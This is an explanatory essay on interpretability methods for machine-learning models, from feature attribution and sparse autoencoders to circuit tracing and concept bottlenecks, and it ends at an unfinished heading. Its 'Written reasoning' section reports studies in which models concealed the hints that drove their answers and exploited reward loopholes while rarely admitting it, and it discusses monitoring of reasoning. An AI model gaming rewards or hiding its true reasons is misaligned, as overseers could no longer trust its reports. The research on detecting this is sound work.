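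Two models score a loan application using two features. The first, *x*, is the share of the past year in which the applicant had work, and the second, *y*, is the share of the loan that a guarantor covers. One model multiplies the features, *f* = *xy*, and the other averages them, *g* = (*x* + *y*)/2. The applicant had work all year and has a guarantor for the whole loan, so both features are 1 and both models output 1. At the baseline, both features are 0 and both models output 0.

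| Order of switching | Change in *f* due to *x* | Change in *f* due to *y* | Change in *g* due to *x* | Change in *g* due to *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, then *y* | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | ½ − 0 = ½ | 1 − ½ = ½ |
| *y*, then *x* | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − ½ = ½ | ½ − 0 = ½ |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two models can lead to different decisions even though their attributions are identical. If the applicant had not worked at all, *f* would fall to 0 and *g* only to one half, so a bank that approves loans at one half or above would refuse her under *f* and accept her under *g*. No one could tell this from the attributions alone, but running each model once with *x* set to 0 would show it.

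The attributions do not show the interaction between the two features. It equals the output with both features switched, minus the two outputs with only one switched, plus the baseline output. This gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for *f* and 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0 for *g*, so an explanation that included this number would distinguish the models. With 300 features, however, the explanation would need 44,850 such numbers, one for each pair, and the adviser would again have too much to take in.

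### The impossibility theorems

The example is one case of a general result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024), which covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if adding two models together also adds their attributions. The Shapley method has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. The theorems also assume that the model comes from a moderately rich class, roughly one whose models can bend often enough, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

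Someone might use the attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether a higher value of some feature would raise the output. Her success can be measured by adding the chance that she answers yes when yes is correct to the chance that she answers no when no is correct. A coin toss totals 100 per cent (50 on each), and so does always answering yes (100 and 0). Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total across all the models in the class.

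Even with a single feature, a complete attribution method can give the same result for two models that respond to that feature in opposite ways. Suppose one model adds half a point for every £1,000 of savings. Another adds a full point for every £1,000 up to £1,500, then subtracts a full point for every £1,000 beyond that. An applicant with £2,000 gets 1 point from either model, so compared with an applicant who has no savings, any complete method must attribute 1 point to her savings in both cases. If she saves another £500, her score rises to 1.25 under the first model and falls to 0.5 under the second. The attribution depends on the total change from the baseline, so it doesn't show her whether saving more would raise or lower her score.

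Despite these theorems, there are several ways to find how changing an input affects a model's output. In a linear model such as the bank's formula, dividing the −1.5 points by the debt ratio of 0.5 gives the weight of −3.0, which determines the effect of any change in the ratio. For tiny changes, the model's slope at the input gives the effect. For larger changes, a person can query the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that this can do better than many complicated attribution methods once someone has defined the task precisely. The theorems show that attributions can fail completely, but they don't establish how often attributions mislead people about the models that banks and hospitals actually train.

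### The cost of computing an explanation

If querying is the better method, the number of queries a good answer takes matters. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use this idea to compare models in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They count one class of model as more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its decisions with less work.

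They studied decision diagrams, perceptrons and neural networks with yes-or-no features and outputs. Decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that branches may rejoin. Perceptrons are weighted sums with a cut-off, like the loan formula. The neural networks are of a standard type with several layers. They asked how few features one would have to change to reverse a decision, and how many of the possible applicants who share certain facts the model would accept. They also asked about sufficient reasons, which are sets of facts about the applicant that guarantee the decision whatever the other facts are.

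| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Harder still |
| Whether a given set of facts is a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Number of applicants accepted | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square or cube. Nobody knows a method that fast for the other entries, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In the worst case, the known exact methods may take twice as long with each added feature.

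It is easy to find the fewest feature changes that would reverse a perceptron's decision, because its features don't interact. A program ranks the features by how far changing each one would move the score towards the other decision, then changes them in that order until the decision reverses. In a neural network, a change that has no effect alone may reverse the decision when combined with others, so features can't be ranked this way.

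The results support the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than trees or weighted sums, but they don't show which of the two simpler models is easier to explain. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for an ordinary decision tree. Counting accepted applicants is hard for a weighted sum, but a program can estimate the number efficiently. Under standard assumptions, no program can do this for neural networks. With a further assumption, Barceló and colleagues also show that finding the fewest changes to an input that would alter the decision is harder for some networks with 36 layers than for similar ones with six.

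Two 2024 papers extend the comparison. *Even-if Explanations* covers statements such as "even if you had halved your debts, the bank would have refused you", and finds that they too are easier to compute for perceptrons and decision diagrams than for neural networks. *Hard to Explain* examines the same three classes of model when explanations may refer only to realistic inputs. In the bank example, this restriction rules out useless counterfactuals, such as one about a teenager with forty years of employment.

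Worst-case hardness results may not apply to networks used in practice. Researchers prove them by constructing networks that contain difficult puzzles, and a network trained on loan data may contain none. A bank may also accept a short list of changes that reverses the decision, even if a shorter one exists. The amount of computation also doesn't show what a person can understand, since a computer can quickly find the fewest changes even in a tree too large for anyone to understand. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. The results do support Sokol and Flach's proposal to let a program do the searching, at least for finding the fewest changes in trees and weighted sums, where the program's short answer is guaranteed to be correct.

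### Experiments with small models

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how a model's size affects the people reading it, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the selling prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. Four groups had the help of a linear model, which used either eight features or only floor area and the number of bathrooms, with its weights either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each flat, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

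After practising on ten flats, participants looked at twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow their model more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

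The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these errors than those who could not. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual flats almost eliminated the difference, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the flats. Participants also corrected the errors better when they had to estimate the price themselves before seeing the model. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw all eight weights did worst at both guessing the model's predictions and estimating prices.

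The participants were members of the public who were paid a flat fee and had nothing at stake, and a professional valuer might have noticed the extra bathrooms. Still, the experiments show that eight visible weights can be too many for someone who is also trying to do a job. They also support the earlier point that knowing what a model will predict is different from knowing when it will be wrong.

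Small decision trees can also be misread. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* cites findings by Bell and colleagues (2022) on the belief that the feature at the top of a tree must be the most important. Suppose a bank's tree first splits applicants by whether they are existing customers. The bank refuses existing customers with three or more missed payments and everyone else with two or more. The first split affects the decision only for people with exactly two missed payments. A tree with missed payments at the top could produce exactly the same decisions, so a feature's position may reflect only how someone drew the tree.

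The same rule can be easier to use in another format. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, found that people classified cases faster and more accurately with tables than with trees or written rules. People were slower and made more mistakes when the tables, trees or rules were larger. A better layout can therefore make a small model easier to follow, but it helps less when the model has 44,850 interactions.

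### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If large models are too complex for people to understand, developers could build smaller ones. Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always agreed with the model would make the model unnecessary. If a simplified version matches the original in 90 per cent of cases, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether hers is one of those.

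Her best-known example is a rule list that a computer program learned from the Broward County records that ProPublica used. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which is right for roughly two people in three.

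Anyone can memorise the list and easily see its flaws. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. A defence lawyer could object to that in court within a minute of reading it. Eric Loomis's lawyer had no comparable opportunity, although secrecy was a greater obstacle than complexity in his case.

Rudin argues that for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as criminal or credit records, complex models often predict little or no better than simple ones once developers have prepared the data carefully. Her theoretical argument starts from the observation that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. If a model classifies 80 per cent of 1,000 past borrowers correctly, that figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so a bank often can't tell which of several candidates is best. If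 the set of equally good models is large, it may well include a simple one. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise*, argue that such sets tend to be larger when the data are noisy, as they often are in lending and criminal justice.

This makes a simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one, so someone has to look for it. The search is also worthwhile because equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. An applicant refused a loan by one model might have been accepted by another, and part of the explanation for her refusal is then that the bank chose the first model over the second.

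Recent work has reopened the question of whether complex models are more accurate even on tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a large neural network on millions of artificial tables and then applied it to real ones. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed the strongest existing methods by a wide margin. That margin is an average over many datasets and may vanish on a noisy one, so it makes sense for a bank to test both a complex model and a readable one on its own records. If the complex model is one percentage point more accurate, it makes 100 fewer mistakes for every 10,000 applicants, and the bank has to weigh those against the mistakes that people would catch only in a model they can read.

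Babic and Cohen also want developers to face such trade-offs openly, including in medicine.

### Images, text and large language models

Rudin's argument is weakest for data without meaningful columns, such as images. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and no short rule about particular pixels could identify a tumour, because the tumour might be anywhere in the picture. Rudin and several colleagues therefore developed networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, so that a bird's classification can be explained by a similar beak in a training picture. People can follow this last step, but the network still calculates similarity in a large computation that nobody can follow, and the parts it rates as similar may not look similar to people.

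The gap is wider for language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can write an essay or summarise a contract. A developer who needs those abilities therefore can't use an interpretable model, though a bank scoring loan applications still can.

Reviewing the training data by hand is also impractical. Sarkar calculates that fifty people would need nearly 300 working days to check the labels in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures, if they spent 30 seconds on each picture. A thousand people reading eight hours a day would need almost four years to read the text used to train GPT-3.

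Researchers can trace parts of the calculation inside a language model if they can find recognisable concepts there. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the traced steps, even for prompts of a few dozen words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the calculation. Software may do more of this interpretation in future, but people would then need a way to check its summaries.

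### What simplified explanations leave out

When no simpler model will do, people have to rely on partial explanations of a complex one. Sarkar compares explanation to lossy compression, which shrinks a photo file by discarding detail. People can absorb only so much, so explanations of larger models must leave out more.

One response is to explain only how the model behaves near a single decision. Methods such as LIME fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs for inputs similar to the one in question. Near the applicant who worked all year and has a full guarantor (*x* = *y* = 1), the model *f* = *xy* behaves almost exactly like *x* + *y* − 1. If both features fall to 0.9, the model gives 0.81 and the approximation gives 0.80. If both fall to 0.5, they give 0.25 and 0. If both fall to 0, the model gives 0 and the approximation gives −1, a score the model never produces. The explanation is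 accurate only for small changes, and the sum *x* + *y* − 1 doesn't show how large a change can be before the explanation becomes misleading.

A counterfactual explanation avoids approximation because a program can check it by running the model, but it is less general. An applicant who learns that one fewer missed payment would have been enough for approval knows only one fact about a model with a vast number of possible inputs.

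Zerilli defends simplified explanations against Rudin. People who want to know whether a decision was justified don't normally ask for a complete account of the decision maker's thinking. They accept reasons based on beliefs and aims, for example that a judge was lenient because she thought the offender was remorseful. Zerilli argues that explaining a model in roughly this form is often good enough, provided the explanation also tracks the model's behaviour.

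That condition is hard to meet. The bank that secretly penalised certain postcodes could give an explanation that correctly predicted its decisions for everyone who lived elsewhere. Language models raise the same difficulty, because they can write out reasons of the kind Zerilli has in mind. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models were recent at the time, and newer ones may do better or worse, but a fluent explanation clearly doesn't prove that a model has reported what led to its answer.

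In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) suggest focusing on what the audience needs to learn instead of trying to explain very complex systems completely. Describing a model's limitations, or letting people probe it themselves, may be enough. For the bank, this could mean telling an applicant when an explanation holds. For example, the letter could say that each £1,000 of debt she repays will raise her score by about 0.2 points, for the first £5,000, if her income stays within a tenth of its present level. The bank can test that statement by running the model across the stated range before it sends the letter, and the applicant knows when to ask for a new explanation.

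## What studies of features and model internals show about semantic mapping

A bank can tell an applicant how each £1,000 of debt she repays will change her score because they both know what debt is. If the bank instead told her that she would gain 0.4 points for each unit of feature f17, the explanation could be just as accurate, but she would learn nothing useful from it. Researchers study this semantic mapping barrier by examining the quantities a model uses and trying to match them to human concepts.

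Mann and colleagues distinguished familiar concepts in an unfamiliar format from patterns for which people have no concept. A feature's name may also mislead people about what the feature represents. Researchers can decode an unfamiliar format, and developers can correct a misleading name. But when people have no concept for a pattern, they must learn a new one or do without an explanation of that part of the model.

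### Burrell's digit recogniser and spam filter

Even small models can have this problem. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper discusses a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network calculates weighted sums of a picture's pixels and uses them to choose a digit. Each sum has one weight per pixel, so Burrell could display its weights as a small picture. A person describing a 7 might mention a horizontal bar and a diagonal line, but the pictures showed only blotches that matched no part of a digit people would name. Anyone can look at the pictures one at a time, so complexity is not the main difficulty.

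Burrell's spam filter uses ordinary words as features. "Our", "click" and "remov" (a stem covering "remove" and "removed") were among the words with the highest weights. She tried the filter on a familiar type of fraudulent email, in which a stranger offers the reader a share of a fortune. People recognise the fraud by its story, whereas the filter ignores word order and adds up the weights of individual words. Someone who has seen a few of the weights can predict that deleting "our" will lower an email's spam score, but they will have trouble guessing which other words raise it, because they don't see why "our" would be a sign of fraud.

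### What confused child-welfare screeners

Professionals have similar trouble with models they use at work. In the United States, child-welfare screeners decide whether a report of possible abuse needs an investigation, usually as a team and within ten minutes. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year's work with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk model. The model was a weighted sum of 461 features, such as the parents' ages and past reports. It predicted how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years, and converted this to a score from 1 to 20.

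The screeners first tried the score on real past cases, without any explanation of it. One team said it didn't understand what the score meant well enough to use it properly. The researchers then built Sibyl, a tool with several displays. The main one listed the features that had raised or lowered a child's score, with a bar showing the size of each contribution. Another let screeners change a feature and see the new score.

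Twelve data scientists and social scientists tested the tool, and then 13 of the screeners did. They worked through anonymised reports of abuse paired with artificial data for the model's features. The screeners found the list of contributions helpful in 91.8 per cent of their 73 case analyses, and the what-if display in 16.4 per cent.

Most of their confusion concerned the features. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Such phrases arise when developers prepare data for a weighted sum. The sum needs numbers, so they routinely replace a category like "role" with a yes-or-no column for each possible value. The example is a true statement, but a screener has to work out that it describes a child who isn't listed as a sibling. The researchers rewrote such statements as ordinary sentences, like "child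 does not have siblings".

Age caused a different problem because the model included it several times, as a number and as a set of age bands. Suppose the tool shows a contribution of 0 for a baby's age in years, +0.9 for being under one, and −0.1 for not being between one and three. A screener who saw the 0 might conclude that age made no difference. Because the contributions can be summed, the researchers could combine them into a single line for age, +0.8 in this example, without changing the model or its scores.

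Clearer wording could not fix every feature. One participant saw that missing birth dates for both parents had substantially lowered a child's risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective". The feature may reflect how officials filled in the file more than it reflects the parents. If so, its name is misleading, because it leads screeners to look for a reason in the family's life.

Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether the tool improved decisions. The artificial data may also have caused some of the confusion, since participants noticed discrepancies between the reports and the tool. But the study exposes a gap in the case for interpretable models. A weighted sum is one of the simplest kinds of model, and the screeners still had trouble with it because of the features it used.

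### Features that people can use

*The Need for Interpretable Features* draws on this project and four others, in education, computer security, healthcare and satellite monitoring. Its review of 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features found that only 30 offered any definition or measure of them, and that only one had directly measured interpretability by testing people. Zytek and colleagues therefore divided the idea into separate properties. The main ones for people who make decisions with a model are these:

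| Property | What it requires | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | The reader knows the words and codes | Age | x12 |
| Human-worded | The phrasing is natural for the reader | "The child has no siblings" | "The child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | It refers to something in the world that the reader can reason about | Age | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it is related to the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed | Missing birth dates, for risk to a child |
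| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the original data | Average heart rate, shown with the recording | A value that software filled in without marking it |
| Simulatable | The reader could recalculate it | Total miles travelled per year | "Yearly miles", which could be a total or an average |

A feature can have some of these properties without the others. For example, f17 is simulatable because anyone who has its recipe can recalculate it, but it isn't understandable.

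The bank can solve that problem without changing a single decision. Its formula adds 0.4 × f17, and f17 is itself a sum, so the bank can multiply out the recipe and drop the name:

0.4 × f17 = 0.004 × months at address − 0.04 × weekly card payments before noon + 0.08 × direct debits

For the refused applicant, this gives 0.12 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.20, the same as before. Now she can see that her card payments before noon lowered her score by 0.16 points, and she can reasonably ask what they have to do with repaying a loan. The method works because f17 is a sum. If it were a complicated product of thirty quantities, multiplying it out would only replace an unfamiliar feature with a complicated expression.

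The best wording also depends on the reader's job. Security analysts in one of the five projects preferred the original network logs to the features that developers had calculated from them, because they needed to investigate particular internet addresses. But teachers benefited from combined features such as "participation", which summarised students' work in an online course. The researchers drew the taxonomy from their own projects and do not claim that it is complete. They also did not test whether people draw more correct inferences from features with more of these properties.

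### How researchers find a concept inside a network

Developers can rename input features because somebody chose them, but networks that analyse images or text also build their own features. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* compares the two kinds in psychiatry. A specialist might choose to measure the thickness of the cortex in a brain scan, whereas a network trained directly on scans may use quantities that nobody selected and that match no measurement in the field.

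At each layer, a network turns its input into a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list. A direction that represents a concept is called a concept vector.

Suppose a language model has only three activations. Researchers give it many prompts about football and find average activations of (5, 2, 1). For prompts about other subjects, the average is (2, 2, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 0, −2), a candidate vector for football.

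Researchers can then use the vector to read new activations. If a new text produces (4, 7, 2), they subtract the general average to get (2, 5, −1), multiply each number by its counterpart in the vector, and add the results to get 6 + 0 + 2 = 8. A text that produces (1, 7, 4) scores −5. If the label is right, texts about football should score high and other texts low, even among texts the researchers did not use to find the vector.

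A high score shows that the activations contain information about football, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add the vector to the activations while the model processes a text about something else, or remove it while the model processes a text about football. If the label is right, the output should change as though the subject had changed, and unrelated behaviour should stay the same.

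Early work relied mainly on reading activations. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared the activations of individual units in image networks with pictures in which people had outlined objects, materials and colours. They called a unit a lamp detector, for instance, if the areas where it was most active overlapped enough with the outlined lamps. The threshold was lenient: the overlap had to be only 4 per cent of the total area covered by either. When they mixed the activations together in a way that preserved all the information, they found far fewer detectors, because the network still represented the concepts but many no longer matched individual units.

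Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find a vector for stripes, they fitted a boundary between a network's activations for striped pictures and those for random pictures, and took the direction perpendicular to it. They then reported the share of zebra pictures for which a tiny step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". This tests a concept's influence on the score as well as its presence in the activations, but it cannot reveal a concept that nobody has proposed.

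Labels based on a few examples can also mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated parts of a language model. In one collection of texts, the sentences seemed to share an obvious theme, but in another, the same part seemed to represent something else.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Some patterns in a network may not match anything people have a name for. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They took small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, and altered each one very slightly until a trained network classified it as a randomly chosen kind. They then labelled each photograph with its new class, so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. For example, a photograph that still looked like a dog might be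 labelled as a cat.

A new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a stricter version, the visible contents of the training pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still got about 44 per cent right. The alterations therefore contained patterns that people can't see but that help to distinguish real cats from real dogs. The experiment shows that a model's features can be useful without being meaningful to anyone, though it doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on such patterns.

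### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can avoid proposing every concept in advance by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into candidate concepts. The method relies on the hypothesis that a language model represents far more concepts than it has activations, but uses only a few of those concepts at any point in a text.

Let *x* be the list of activations at one point. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, calculates a strength *z* for each of *m* candidates. It takes weighted sums of *x* and, in the basic version, sets any negative result to zero. Its second half, the decoder, has a direction *d* for each candidate, and tries to rebuild the activations by adding the directions in proportion to their strengths:

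*x* ≈ *x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Training adjusts the weights and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large collection of text:

Loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the sum of the squared errors in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty equal to the total strength of the candidates used, multiplied by λ. If λ is 0.1, rebuilding the activations with three candidates of strength 1 and an error of 0.10 gives a loss of 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. Using a single candidate of strength 2 raises the error to 0.15 but lowers the loss to 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, so training favours the single candidate. Researchers hope that descriptions with few parts will have parts that people recognise, but the loss does not require this.

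The candidates start without names, so researchers usually have a language model label them. In one common procedure, the language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a candidate and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A separate copy then reads 100 new passages, half of which activate the candidate, and uses the description to predict which ones do. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions, and random guessing would score 0.5.

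In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found a candidate feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model began describing itself as the bridge. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" thus predicted both when the feature would be active and what amplifying it would do, although such an extreme setting reveals little about the feature's role in ordinary conversations.

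Several later tests have cast doubt on whether feature labels are reliable in general. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. In their more realistic version, where some directions were common and others rare, three of the four types of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Yet all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, which shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the directions used to create them.

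Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose learning they had restricted. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay close to a random starting point. This version scored 0.87 for the accuracy of its labels, and the ordinary one scored 0.90. On a test of whether people could edit one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language, the restricted version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has discovered the model's own concepts.

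The comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it appears from those figures. "Close" allowed each direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6, so the learned directions contribute something. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

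Other findings raise doubts about the candidate features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and found, in one large example, that only about 30 per cent of the features were shared. Chanin and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption*, describe features that seem to represent words beginning with a certain letter but stay inactive for some of those words because a more specific feature activates instead. Someone who trusted the label "begins with S" would make wrong predictions about those words. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported that simpler methods detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

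### Following a concept through a calculation

After identifying a concept in a model, researchers still need to find out what the model does with it. Anthropic's circuit tracing investigates this by replacing parts of a language model with components similar to sparse autoencoders, then estimating how strongly each candidate feature influences others as the model produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The traced steps led from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the candidate features for Texas with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

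This is better evidence than a high label score because the researchers predicted a specific new answer from the label. But they got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement components are also imperfect copies, so parts of the calculation appear in the diagram only as unexplained error.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a tiny change in one layer's activations affects the activations in the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later ones. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts gives a table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. If *h* is the list of activations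 and *W* the weights that the model uses to choose its next word, then, leaving out a rescaling step:

Word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

The result is a ranked list of words. A change might make a model output "spider" on one prompt for some peculiar reason, but averaging across many prompts leaves only the effects that recur.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the model's answer, 8. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer became 6. Across 50 similar prompts, a swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

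Another experiment shows why reading and intervention can disagree. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed the word "Spanish" whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who had only seen "Spanish" in the lens might have wrongly assumed that it controlled the language of the continuation. The results were similar for all eight passages they tried.

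Gurnee and colleagues also found concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations much as in the football example. They split each vector into a part they could build from a few word vectors and a remainder, then tested both on 90 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. Swapping the word-based part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases, though that part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the swap from indirectly affecting the word-based part.

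These are some of the strongest results so far for familiar concepts in an unfamiliar format. They reveal much less about patterns without names, because the lens can only produce words from the model's vocabulary. It splits "prompt injection" into two words and cannot show how the words in a list are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, especially in the first third of the layers. Anthropic states in its summary that most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve these word-related activations. An auditor could therefore miss an important part of a calculation even with readable lists from many points in it.

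### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer, so the audience doesn't have to match numbers to concepts. The reasoning explains the answer only if it corresponds to the calculation that produced the answer, so these methods may still be needed.

A model's explanation of its reasoning doesn't always match its internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one set of steps estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. A model can also work through steps without writing them down. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. A lens applied to the model's internals showed "nine" and then "seven", but the output contained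 only the sentence.

The most common way to test faithfulness is to add something to the question that should not affect the answer and check whether the model mentions it. In the hint experiment by Chen, Benton and colleagues, the models usually did not mention the hint that had changed their answers. The same researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high reward for wrong answers. The models used the loophole in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

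Those experiments used influences that a model could follow without writing out its reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried harder hints, including some that a model had to work through in several steps. When models needed to write out the steps to use a hint, those steps almost always revealed it. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that reading a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour substantially better than watching only its actions and final answers.

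Written reasoning is therefore most informative about problems that a model can't solve without it, and a loan decision may not be one of them. A language model that could approve or refuse an application immediately might write a sensible paragraph about debts regardless of what actually determined its decision. The bank could test for this by resubmitting the same application with different postcodes. If the decision changes and the paragraph never mentions the postcode, the explanation is unfaithful. However, the test works only for influences that somebody thinks to check, and people are unlikely to think of checking a pattern that has no name.

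### Building human concepts into the model

Developers can also require a network to use concepts that people have chosen. Koh, Nguyen, Tang and colleagues did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part of their network estimated clinical signs, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, from knee X-rays. The second part predicted the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. A doctor could check the estimates, correct any mistakes, and see how the prediction changed. On this task the models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

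The estimates may contain information that their names don't suggest, a problem called leakage. Suppose a bank's network estimates whether an applicant has a stable income, and gives 0.71 to stable earners from one district and 0.72 to those from another. A loan officer would treat the two figures as equivalent, but the second part of the network could use the difference to penalise applicants from one district. The name "stable income" would then be misleading, because the estimate also encodes where the applicant lives.

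Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only its estimates of whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. Those concepts don't help with other digits, such as 3 or 8, but the network still classified them clearly better than chance because its estimates varied slightly with the digits' shapes.

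Rounding each estimate to yes or no prevents this leakage, since 0.71 and 0.72 both become yes. But it also treats an applicant with an estimate of 0.51 like one with 0.99, and accuracy can fall if the chosen concepts leave out something important. People must label many training examples with each concept. Concept bottlenecks therefore suit fields such as radiology, where specialists already agree on the signs that matter, better than tasks where the useful patterns are unknown.

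### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

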